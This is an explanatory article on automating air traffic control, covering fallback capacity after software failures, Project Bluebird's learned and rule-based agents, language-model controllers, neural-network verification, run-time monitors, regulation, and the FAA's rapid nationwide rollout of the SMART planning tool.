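When the American network failed, controllers already knew where those 3,500 aircraft were and what they had told each one to do. Their radios and radar worked less well than usual, but there were few enough aircraft for people to separate. If software had been separating them, the FAA could have allowed more into the air, and controllers would have had to take over traffic that no person had been managing.

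Take the earlier example of a controller who can manage 15 aircraft alone, but whose sector holds 25 with a program's help. Suppose that the program fails across the whole country, that every flight lasts two hours, and that take-offs have been evenly spaced. The FAA stops departures at once. Neighbouring sectors are just as full, so they can't take the extra aircraft, and the number in each sector falls only as flights land. If *n* is the number of aircraft in the sector when the program fails and *D* is the length of a flight, the time until the controller is down to 15 is

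*D* × (1 − 15/*n*)

For 25 aircraft, that is 48 minutes. The last column of the table measures total overload by adding up the time each aircraft above the limit spends in the sector.

| Aircraft in the sector at failure | Number above the limit | Minutes until 15 remain | Overload, in aircraft-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | 75 |
| 25 | 10 | 48 | 240 |
| 30 | 15 | 60 | 450 |

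Increasing traffic by a quarter, from 20 aircraft to 25, more than triples the overload. The controller is as capable as before, but the program has allowed traffic to grow beyond what she can handle. In practice she would do worse than the table suggests, because she would need time to work out what each aircraft was doing, and her skills might have faded.

A failure in one sector would be much easier to handle, because neighbouring sectors could stop sending it traffic. If aircraft take 15 minutes to cross the sector, the same formula gives six minutes for the number of aircraft to fall from 25 to 15. A fallback that works well for local failures could therefore be inadequate for a national one, and the November failure reached 17 centres at once.

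When NATS introduced its flight plan system in Britain in the late 1990s, people did most of the work. Software largely took over in 2004. By 2023, NATS had enough manual capacity to correct the flight plans the software rejected, but far too little to replace the software.

Defenders of automation can reply that a better program should also fail less often, but fewer failures may not make up for a larger overload in each one. If the program that allows 25 aircraft failed a third as often as the one that allows 20, the total overload over the years would be about the same, and passengers would have had more flights. That would favor the better program if harm grew in proportion to overload, but harm probably grows faster, because a controller with five aircraft too many may fall a little behind, while one with fifteen too many may lose track of the traffic altogether.

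### Keeping the fallback strong enough

The surest remedy is to cap traffic at a level that people could handle if the program failed. Regulators sometimes limit traffic to suit the people managing it. In November 2025, with controllers working unpaid during a government shutdown, the FAA (2025) announced a temporary 10% cut in flights at 40 busy airports. But a permanent cap would give up much of what automation offers. If controllers in the example could tolerate 12 minutes of overload, the formula would allow only 16 aircraft per sector, one more than without the program. The program could still save fuel or reduce workload, but an agency that bought it to fit in more flights would gain little.

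A less restrictive option is to limit traffic only when a failure is most likely, such as during scheduled work. The El Dorado work was done on a Friday afternoon, with thousands of aircraft in the air. MeriTalk reported that the FAA typically did such work at remote sites during the day, though it generally maintained its major facilities at night. The agency said it would now reconsider the timing. If the same flood had started at 3 a.m., controllers would have had far fewer aircraft to land. Changing the timing would not help with failures unrelated to scheduled work, such as the one in Britain.

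Another approach is to run different software in the backup, which keeps more capacity available when the main program stops. NATS already does this for its most critical systems, such as radio and radar. It had not done so for flight plans because of the cost of building, integrating and approving a second program. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any other provider that had.

The backup could do less than the main program and still help. Suppose a simple conflict checker, written separately, let the controller in the example manage 20 aircraft instead of 15. The overload after a failure would last 24 minutes instead of 48, and its total would fall from 240 aircraft-minutes to 60. The checker would have to work without relying on whatever made the main program fail.

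Drills can't much increase the number of aircraft a controller can separate, but they can shorten the delay before departures stop. In the 25-aircraft example, every ten minutes of that delay adds 100 aircraft-minutes of overload. Drills also reveal mundane, overlooked problems. During NATS' 2023 failure, its conference-call system could not handle all the airlines and airports that needed information, and some regional airports learned of the failure from BBC News. The panel thought realistic testing would have revealed the conference-call system's limits beforehand.

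The panel recommended regular rehearsals involving the whole industry, which it described as common practice in other sectors. The report on the 2014 outage had already found a significant lack of planning and coordination for major incidents. A useful drill would include a backup that doesn't work and a fault that comes back after every restart, since both have happened in real failures.

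## Can systems that learn from data be trusted to separate aircraft?

The flight plan software that stopped at Swanwick in 2023 followed rules that people had written, so investigators could trace the failure to a step the programmers had left out. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Investigators may not be able to trace its mistakes to a missing step, because thousands of numbers together produce each answer.

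No country lets a system that learns from data separate airliners. The maker of SMART, the FAA's new planning tool, says controllers will keep that job, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Researchers are studying whether software could do it. One of the most thorough efforts is Project Bluebird, which involves more than 40 experts from NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*.

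### How a learned controller works

Bluebird's researchers have built several agents, programs that control aircraft in a simulator. One uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries instructions, gets a score after each one, and gradually comes to favour those that lead to high scores. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that controls two aircraft.

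Its inputs are ten numbers. Four describe each aircraft: the turn it would need to head for the next point on its route, the turn it would need for the point after that, its distance from the centre of the route, and the time since its last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The inputs don't include height because both aircraft stay at 30,000 feet.

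Every six seconds, the interval between radar updates in Britain, the agent either does nothing or turns one of the aircraft 10 degrees left or right. It has five possible actions, while a real controller has more than 100 for each aircraft. If the agent picks the same turn seven times in a row, a separate routine combines them into one instruction to turn 70 degrees.

A small neural network makes each choice by multiplying the inputs by weights adjusted during training and adding the results. The researchers first ran 2 million six-second steps to teach the agent to follow routes, then 30 million more with a penalty for dangerous encounters. The steps add up to about six years of simulated traffic.

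The penalty depends on the present distance between the aircraft, *d*, and the distance at which they would pass if they kept their headings, *s*, both in nautical miles. When *d* is below 150, each step costs

2 × (1 − *d*/150) × e^(−(*s*/5)²)

Take the earlier example of two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each, now 80 miles apart.

| Instruction | Predicted passing distance | Safety penalty per step |
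|---|---|---|
| None | 0 miles | 0.93 |
| One aircraft turns right 10° | 7.0 miles | 0.13 |
| Both turn right 10° | 13.9 miles | Less than 0.001 |

One small turn removes most of the penalty. But each instruction adds a penalty of its own, which starts at 0.3 a step and fades to zero over a minute, so the agent learns to avoid unnecessary instructions. An aircraft that held its new heading for 40 miles would end up about 7 miles from the centre of its route, where the penalty is 0.74 a step. The agent therefore gains by turning the two aircraft back towards their routes once they have passed each other.

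Nothing in the formula marks 5 miles as a legal limit. When two aircraft are 80 miles apart, the penalty is 0.36 a step if they are predicted to pass at 4.9 miles and 0.33 if they are predicted to pass at 5.1. This smooth slope helps with training because it rewards small improvements long before the aircraft are in danger, but it only encourages the agent to keep them apart and doesn't enforce a minimum distance. The agent can also earn a bonus of up to 35 points at the end of a run for getting the aircraft out of the sector properly and with few instructions, whether or not they stayed 5 miles apart.

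The quality of the agent's training depends on its simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for more realistic training. It covers the high-altitude airspace that NATS controls from its London centre and draws on a database of more than 20 million flights. The model varies how fast aircraft climb and how long pilots take to respond. It also gives the agent a wind forecast but moves the aircraft with a different, hidden wind. Without this variation, an agent could learn exact flight paths that real aircraft never repeat. The simulator runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed. The two-aircraft agent used the same platform, but with an invented sector and simplified aircraft.

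### Can the agents pass the trainees' exam?

NATS expects its trainees to do more than avoid losses of separation, which researchers can count automatically. Trainees spend five months on a first course, which includes about 30 practice exercises in an imaginary sector called Medway, and then take a simulator exam. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two Bluebird agents a version of that exam. Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises while NATS instructors watched and wrote reports. An assessor then decided whether the agent's work in each of four areas was satisfactory.

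| Was it satisfactory? | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assessors reported no loss of separation by either agent. On its own, this is weak evidence of safety, because after an hour and a half without a loss we can be 95% confident only that losses happen less than about twice an hour. But the agents failed on safety for a reason other than loss of separation.

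Suppose an airliner is climbing through the height of another on a crossing path and is predicted to pass 6 miles behind it. The two may not stay separated if the pilots are slow to turn or the wind changes. NATS teaches trainees to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, so that they stay apart even if nobody gives another instruction. Instructors call this ensuring separation, and they found six cases in which Hawk had failed to do it, along with one unsafe clearance.

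This standard is demanding but justified, because aircraft that a controller has separated this way will stay safely apart even if the radio or the agent itself fails in the next minute.

Neither Hawk nor Falcon learns from data. Hawk follows a decision tree that its designers built from interviews with controllers and instructors. Falcon repeatedly varies a plan for all the aircraft and keeps the best versions. ARGOS, EUROCONTROL's prototype, also relies on hand-built methods. So people can follow the reasoning of the agents that have come closest to passing a controller's exam.

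That helped Hawk improve. In January, instructors complained that it had let aircraft leave the sector at the wrong height, and one of these errors involved two other sectors. The designers changed its logic, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. To fix the same fault in a learned agent, designers would have to change the scoring or the training traffic, train it again, and check that nothing else had got worse.

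The grades seem fairly reliable. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 and were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees. The instructors could still share a bias, however. Falcon's routes looked less like what the college teaches, which may explain part of its low mark for controlling.

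A bigger problem is that a pass would show less about a program than about a person. The exam samples a few skills, and the college can assume that a human has many others, such as noticing that a pilot sounds confused. A program that passed might have none of these other abilities. The machine version also leaves out radio conversation, aircraft without working transponders, and negotiation with neighbouring sectors. Even people who pass the exam qualify only for more advanced training.

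### How well do the learned agents do?

The reinforcement learning agent was tested on a much easier task, with only two aircraft at the same height. In 100 simulated half-hours, the aircraft lost separation once. They lost it nine times under another version of the agent, which could directly order turns of up to 90 degrees and so had 37 actions to choose from instead of five. Having more options made the task harder to learn, which suggests that an agent would struggle to learn the full job.

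One loss in 50 hours would be a poor record for a human controller handling two aircraft, although these runs may contain more conflicts per hour than real traffic. The better agent also gave an average of 81 instructions per run. At that rate, a sector with 15 aircraft would need about 20 instructions a minute, far more than a controller could send and pilots could read back on one radio channel.

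Other learned agents have done well in published studies, but Carvell and colleagues argue that most of these studies simplify the job too much. In an influential study by Brittain and Wei, all the aircraft flew at the same height and the agent could change only their speed. Others allowed turns but no climbs or descents. One of the more realistic studies penalised only actual losses of separation, so its agent could score well with clearances that an instructor would fail.

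All these results come from simulation. Bluebird also aims to run a live shadow trial of a sector, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes as the world's first. Aerospace America reported plans for an experiment in 2026 in which an agent would receive real-time traffic data.

A shadow trial of a separation agent can't show what the agent's decisions would have led to when they differ from the real controller's. If the agent would turn an aircraft left but the controller has it climb, the real traffic from then on reflects the climb. Bluebird's simulator can address this by replaying real aircraft outside the sector and simulating them once they enter. That would expose the agent to real traffic patterns, but the pilots responding to its instructions would still be simulated.

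### Can a language model do the job?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can at least hold a controller's side of a conversation with a pilot. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio exchanges of a small aircraft on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They gave the pilot's 36 calls, one at a time, to nine language models playing the controller. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5.

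The models averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall rating, scored 2.86 for correctness. A human expert gave 180 replies an average of 3.79 for correctness, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5. Both rated correctness lowest, though the expert could see GPT-5.5's scores.

Mistakes also built up over the conversation. With the most detailed set of rules, some models started answering "Roger" to everything. Each "Roger" became part of the record the model read before its next reply, which made another more likely. In one case, a model answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and given the pilot the next frequency. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it handled the same call correctly.

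The test was unfair to the models because they had no radar picture, and a human controller who could only read the pilot's words would also struggle. However, the grading favored the models, because GPT-5.5 graded only the replies that most resembled the real controller's. The test also excluded GPT-5.5, which was newer than the candidates, so that it could act as judge.

A mistake that sounds natural is especially dangerous on the radio, because the readback won't reveal it and pilots may have less reason to question it than one that sounds odd.

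Language models have done better with direct access to traffic data. In 2024, Andriuškevičius and Sun connected language-model agents to a traffic simulator, and the best versions resolved all but one of 120 imminent conflicts involving up to four aircraft. With one failure in 120, the true failure rate could still be 4%. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) lists recurring problems in this research, including slow responses, invented facts and answers that change with the wording of the request.

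Some researchers take a more cautious approach, in which a conventional program works out several safe solutions and the language model only ranks them by the preferences a controller has stated in words. If the ranking is bad, traffic is less efficient but aircraft stay safely separated. Ghazanfari and colleagues likewise advise keeping current models out of the control loop, and suggest using them to draft routine messages or check recordings.

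### What about events nobody planned for?

The engineer who led the National Academies staffing study argued in a CNN piece that technology can do only what its designers planned for. If so, it will fail when controllers contribute most to safety, which in her view is when conditions are worst, such as when an aircraft has a severe problem or a large area of airspace closes.

This is certainly true of the two-aircraft agent. None of its ten inputs could indicate that a pilot doesn't know whether the landing gear is down, so no amount of training would help.

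A more complete agent could fail more subtly. Suppose an airliner at 36,000 feet loses cabin pressure and its pilots dive to 10,000 feet without waiting for a clearance. At 5,000 feet a minute, the aircraft loses 1,000 feet every 12 seconds, or two radar updates. An agent trained only on flights in which pilots followed instructions might keep predicting that the aircraft will stay at 36,000 feet, and fail to detect a conflict with the traffic below. A human controller would hear the emergency call and start moving other aircraft out of the way.

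Nobody yet knows how well Bluebird's agents would handle unusual events. The simulator can represent a pilot who misunderstands an instruction, but radio failures, cabin decompressions and aircraft straying into controlled airspace still have to be set up by hand. Pepper and colleagues leave generating them automatically to future work. This gap matters more than any score on routine traffic, because these are the events the engineer thinks people are needed for.

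Language models are a better counterexample to her argument. They will answer a pilot with a landing gear problem even though no designer planned the answer, and it may well be sensible because they have learned from a great deal of text about flying. But there is little reason to trust models in an emergency when they get a routine frequency change wrong.

A learned agent could also practise thousands of decompressions, an advantage over human controllers, who may never handle a real one. Its designers must still think of simulating the event, even though they no longer have to plan the response. Human controllers are not fully reliable in emergencies either, and at LaGuardia a fairly ordinary one was enough to overload one controller.

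### Can anyone prove that a neural network is safe?

The best-known attempt concerns ACAS Xu, the drone version of the new collision avoidance system. Its table of advisories took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers compressed an early version into 45 small neural networks that needed about 3 megabytes. Each network uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to score five options: no alert, a gentle left or right turn, or a sharp left or right turn.

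In 2017, a team at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once we fix which units output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic that a computer can check exactly. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when it had to.

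For example, the team proved that one network advises a sharp right turn for every input within stated ranges where another aircraft is nearby and approaching from the left. Test flights could not prove this, however many were flown. The program also found an input for which another network broke a rule the team expected it to follow.

But these are statements about single decisions. Avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions, so proving such statements doesn't show that a network will prevent collisions. In 2022, Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, drones that followed advice at once, and an intruder that flew straight. They still found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision.

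The two-aircraft Bluebird agent has only 128 units, so existing tools could probably check its individual decisions. Checking them together is harder because the agent makes 300 decisions in half an hour, and each depends on how the aircraft responded to the ones before. A real sector adds more aircraft, heights and uncertain winds. Modern language models have billions of weights, far too many for this kind of proof.

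Somebody also has to write down what to prove. It's easy to express "at least 5 miles or 1,000 feet apart" in mathematics, but harder to express good judgement about a storm. Pepper and colleagues argue that formal methods alone can't replace assessment by trained controllers.

### A simple program with a veto

Engineers can limit what the learned part can do instead of proving that it is safe. The small checker described earlier, called a run-time monitor, does this. It suits learned systems well because engineers need to understand only the monitor.

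The instructors' standard is a good test for the monitor, which could check whether all the aircraft would stay separated if nobody gave another instruction after this clearance. If the traffic starts out meeting that standard, and the monitor approves only clearances that keep it so, then refusing a clearance is always safe, because the aircraft will stay separated under the instructions they already have. This would give aircraft something closer to the safe state that trains have.

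The monitor would still have to predict where aircraft will go. Pepper and colleagues compared two models' predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard model was wrong about the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet a minute, and their own learned model by 566. If errors of that size persisted, the predicted height would be wrong by 1,000 feet, the minimum vertical separation, after one minute with the standard model and in less than two with the learned one.

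A cautious monitor could therefore reserve every height between the aircraft's present height and the one it has been cleared to, rather than rely on one predicted path. This calculation is simple and needs no learned model. However, it would reduce capacity because the monitor would block many safe descents, and an agent whose instructions are repeatedly blocked may need a controller to sort out its traffic.

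The monitor also doesn't cover changes that the agent didn't make. A pilot may turn to avoid a storm, or a new aircraft may enter the sector on a conflicting path. The old arrangement is then unsafe, and something has to issue a new clearance quickly. Designers would need a separate, well-tested method for those cases, or a controller ready to step in.

### Giving it authority in stages

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the target level of safety, so regulators would probably limit its authority at first. It might start in a shadow trial, then suggest clearances, then issue them after a controller approves, and finally act alone in a few quiet sectors.

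Each stage provides evidence that the previous one couldn't. Suggestions show whether controllers find the agent's plans workable, and live clearances show how pilots respond. But a learned system's success in quiet sectors is weaker evidence that it will work in busy ones than the same success would be for a program with simple rules, because a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. Retraining can also change the system's response to any situation, so the agency would have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still counts.

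EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a similar scale in its guidance, with three levels instead of the ten described earlier. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them as a team, and Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they select and carry out actions that a person can override.

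### What do the rules require?

In January 2026, Pepper and colleagues wrote that regulators had published principles for machine learning in air traffic management but no detailed standards existed. Nobody had settled whether an agent and the simulator that trained it should have separate safety cases or share one. Bluebird has started with the simulator. Keane and colleagues set out what evidence would show that it is accurate enough for its intended uses. They do not yet claim to have shown this, and their argument doesn't cover the agents' safety.

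Several bodies are trying to fill the gap:

| Document | What it does | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, building on the guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | A proposal, which EASA put out for comment in November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, on how to develop and approve aviation products that use machine learning | An industry standard, which binds nobody unless regulators adopt it |
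| FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) | Sets out principles, including a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk uses | A plan, not a set of requirements |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Leaves most requirements for aviation to aviation law | Binding, but mostly indirect for air traffic control |

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The first kind is much easier to approve, because the program that passed the tests is the one that controls the traffic. An agent that kept learning would change slightly every day, and the copies in different sectors might come to behave differently.

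The AI Act only partly exempts aviation. When the European Commission writes aviation rules about AI in safety components, it has to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An air traffic agency would face those requirements through aviation rules and its usual regulator.

Britain is outside these EU arrangements, so Bluebird's agents would need approval from the Civil Aviation Authority. Keane and colleagues expect the authority's guidance to resemble EASA's. EASA's guidance is most developed for systems that advise people or work alongside them, so an agent that separates aircraft without a controller approving each clearance would go beyond much of it.

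## How do institutions decide to rely on an automated system, and who answers for it?

Nobody has finished the rules for machine-learning systems that keep aircraft apart. But agencies regularly change their other software, and they have a procedure for deciding whether a change is safe enough. In the autumn of 2026, the FAA expanded SMART, its AI-assisted planning tool, from three airports to the whole country in 50 days. Members of Congress asked whether the FAA had followed that procedure and who would answer for a mistake.

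### From a list of hazards to daily use

The FAA's air traffic staff assess a change in five steps. They describe it, identify the hazards, analyse the risk of each one, compare that risk with what the agency accepts, and reduce the risk if it is too high.

Suppose a centre wants a program that suggests routes around storms. One hazard is that the program's weather data is half an hour old, so it sends 12 flights towards a gap in the storms that has since closed. The crews all ask to turn away at about the same time, into a sector whose controller wasn't expecting them. The assessment team rates how bad the worst realistic outcome would be and how often it might happen, then looks up the combination in a table. If the table puts the risk in the top band, the FAA can't use the program until the team reduces the risk. The team might require the program to show the age of its weather data and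 to stop suggesting routes when the data is more than ten minutes old.

The safety case, which the FAA calls a safety risk management document, records the hazards, ratings, safeguards and evidence. Managers sign it, so there is a record of who accepted the remaining risk.

A shadow trial works better for a program that predicts traffic than for one that separates aircraft. To check a prediction that 18 aircraft will enter a sector between 3:00 and 3:15, staff only have to count the aircraft that do. They learn much less about the routes the program suggests, because nobody flies them during the trial.

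An agency can introduce the program in stages, starting with a few facilities so that a bad suggestion does limited harm. This tests the program only if the agency decides beforehand which results would stop the rollout. If managers choose the threshold after seeing the results, almost any result can look good enough. The agency then monitors the program for as long as it is in use, and should start the process again after a major rewrite.

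The list of hazards is the weak point, because nobody rates, guards against or tests for a danger that isn't on it. AI makes the list harder to write. According to FedScoop's *In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges*, the FAA acknowledged in 2024 that it still had to adapt outside AI risk-management methods to its own work.

### Should one agency run the traffic and oversee it?

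Since 2004, European Union law has required the authority that supervises an air traffic provider to be independent of it. When a provider plans a change, it prepares the safety case and notifies the authority. The authority decides whether to review the change based on how severe the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the provider's argument is. If it does, the provider can't put the change into service without approval.

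This means that someone with no stake in the change reviews the safety case, but only when the authority decides to review it. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but the Civil Aviation Authority did not audit the 2021 rewrite of NATS' flight plan software. That rewrite removed the check that could have prevented the 2023 failure.

The FAA both provides air traffic control and regulates it. Its Air Traffic Organization manages the traffic, and a separate office, created in 2005, oversees that organization. Both answer to the FAA administrator, who answers to the transportation secretary. This arrangement keeps expertise in one place and can speed up decisions. But if the secretary has announced a launch date for a system, an official who wants to postpone it has to tell their own superiors.

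The FAA's record around Washington is concerning. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Two months later, the NTSB reported that between October 2021 and December 2024, a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had access to that data throughout. An outside regulator might also have missed the pattern, but unlike the FAA, it would not have been responsible for keeping those flights moving.

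### Fifty days

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence, describes it as an enhancement to a larger platform that will become the backbone of the agency's national command center. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that the 12-year, $875 million contract covers both SMART and the platform. The platform will replace the FAA's current flow management system, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. The FAA could probably switch off SMART now with little disruption, but it will find it much harder to do without the platform once the old system is gone.

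| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 June | The FAA announces the contract |
| 21 September | Limited use begins around Washington's three main airports |
| 9 October | More than two dozen lawmakers ask the FAA to pause and to answer questions by 19 October |
| 13 October | 23 House Democrats ask GAO to investigate |
| October | The FAA extends SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions |
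| 10 November | The FAA extends it to all 22 en route centres |
| 24 November | 24 House Democrats ask for the validation data by 30 November |
| 20 December | The 90th day after the launch |

In the letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers wrote that they understood the rollout would begin with a 90-day evaluation before nationwide use. The FAA went nationwide on day 50. At the launch, Duffy had suggested a slower pace. "We slow roll this," he said, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, and he doubted that travellers would notice a change by Christmas.

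The evaluation of SMART ends 40 days after the nationwide launch, so the complete results can't inform the decision to launch. The FAA may have been satisfied with the first seven weeks, but it has not published results that would justify launching before the evaluation ended. The early extension isn't necessarily reckless, because SMART works hours or days ahead, where most mistakes cause delay and leave time to correct them.

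### Four reviews of one reroute

Suppose SMART predicts that storms will block the usual route from Atlanta to Washington at 5 p.m. and recommends sending an airliner further east, over the Atlantic. According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the software's output and forward recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The command center sends them to the facilities whose airspace the flight would use, where local managers decide whether to accept them. The airline then receives the new route and can also reject it, the FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

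A dispatcher handles the airline's part of the review, plans the flight, and shares legal responsibility for it with the captain. Once the airliner is flying, controllers separate it from other traffic as they would on any route.

Accounts differ on who at the local facility decides whether to accept a suggestion. The Atlanta newspaper says controllers can accept one, while AVweb and ExecutiveGov say managers decide. If managers decide, a controller may have to handle traffic that somebody else agreed to. The lawmakers asked whether controllers could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it.

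Each reviewer can catch something different. The command center may know that a second storm is forming further north, the local manager may know that a sector's controller is still in training, and the dispatcher may know that the aircraft doesn't carry the life rafts it would need far from land. But if all four reviewers rely on SMART's weather display and it is out of date, they may all approve the same bad route. Requiring four signatures could also make each reviewer less careful, because each may expect the other three to catch any mistakes.

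### What do the FAA's figures show?

The FAA reported on 10 November that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings were 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, so SMART had affected very little of the country's traffic when the agency extended it.

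The benefits also seem to come in bursts. Delta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that 29 of its flights accepted SMART's reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November alone. Guy mentioned one reroute that saved an hour.

These savings are plausible, but they depend on estimates of how long each aircraft would have taken on its original route. The average also leaves out any delay to other flights that had to make room.

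We can learn almost nothing about safety from these figures. FedScoop reported that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, so the relevant question is whether it makes safety worse. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused trouble, the arithmetic used earlier for test flights would let us conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of harmful reroutes is no higher than about 1.7%. It would be better to compare how often a sector received more aircraft than its staff had planned for on days with SMART and on similar days without it.

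Delta, which benefits from the shorter routes and publicly supports the project, also said that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. This rate measures how often managers agreed with the recommendations, which is different from how often the recommendations were right. If 1 recommendation in 50 were dangerous, the 58 would include about one, and most of the eight that managers rejected would have been harmless. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether managers rejected the dangerous one.

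### What did the FAA answer?

The lawmakers' letter of 9 October lists questions that mostly have factual answers. Did the FAA formally decide to put SMART into service, and who made the decision? Did anyone complete and sign a safety risk management document? Did the agency waive any steps to meet the September date? How does SMART perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage? What measured results would count as success in the 90-day evaluation?

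They also asked about the people who would use it. Several sources had told them that frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not speak to its effect on controllers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National, said he was told on launch day that controllers had received no training on the system, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*.

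In public, officials and the company mostly answered that people remain in charge. Duffy called SMART essentially "dumb AI" in an interview quoted in Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, and said controllers would always control the airspace. Air Space Intelligence's chief executive told KUNR that "the machine never makes a decision". The FAA said SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*.

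FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries, though he still wanted independently verified tests. AVweb noted that the FAA's 10 November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Two weeks later, lawmakers wrote that they had still received no substantive proof that the tool had been validated. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports that the FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

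The critics overstate some of the danger. SMART does not separate aircraft, although Beyer said it "holds Americans' lives in its hands". The letter to GAO raised the possibility of SMART "hallucinating" safety-critical information, a problem people mainly associate with chatbots. FedScoop describes SMART as predictive AI, which can be wrong, but usually in the way a weather forecast is wrong.

The lawmakers' questions about documents are much harder to dismiss. Having a human decide is one safeguard, and a safety case would have to show that it works. The White House budget office's rules for federal AI list traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. The rules allow an agency to classify a system as high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. An agency that decides its system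 is not high-impact has to put its reasons in writing, and the lawmakers asked to see them.

### Four seconds to respond

The FAA has relied on human intervention before without testing it properly. The Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017, had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors, so a single faulty reading could activate it. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar control failure and stop it. Federal guidance allowed Boeing to assume they would respond within four seconds.

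In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS shortly after take-off on two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement MCAS would cause but not the sensor failure, which also triggered a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, when the test pilots had faced only one. MCAS also started again five seconds after the crews corrected it.

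Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and the committee found that Boeing had not shared this result with the agency. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer as many as 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on one.

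SMART is much less dangerous than MCAS because it can't move an aircraft and people have minutes or hours to question it. But both approvals depend on somebody noticing when the software is wrong, and an agency can test whether people would. It could simulate a busy afternoon for managers, let the weather data go stale without telling them, and see whether they reject the resulting routes.

That test would need many bad recommendations. Reviewers who caught all ten in one session might still miss a quarter of them in general. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5%, the agency would have to present 59 bad recommendations, and the reviewers would have to reject every one.

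### When is human approval a real check?

A reviewer needs enough time to check each recommendation. Suppose a specialist receives ten an hour, which leaves six minutes for each, enough to compare the old route with the new one and call a facility. If the nationwide rollout raises the number to 60, the specialist will have one minute for each and will probably check only the ones that look odd. The written approval procedure would not change, and the form would still name the same specialist.

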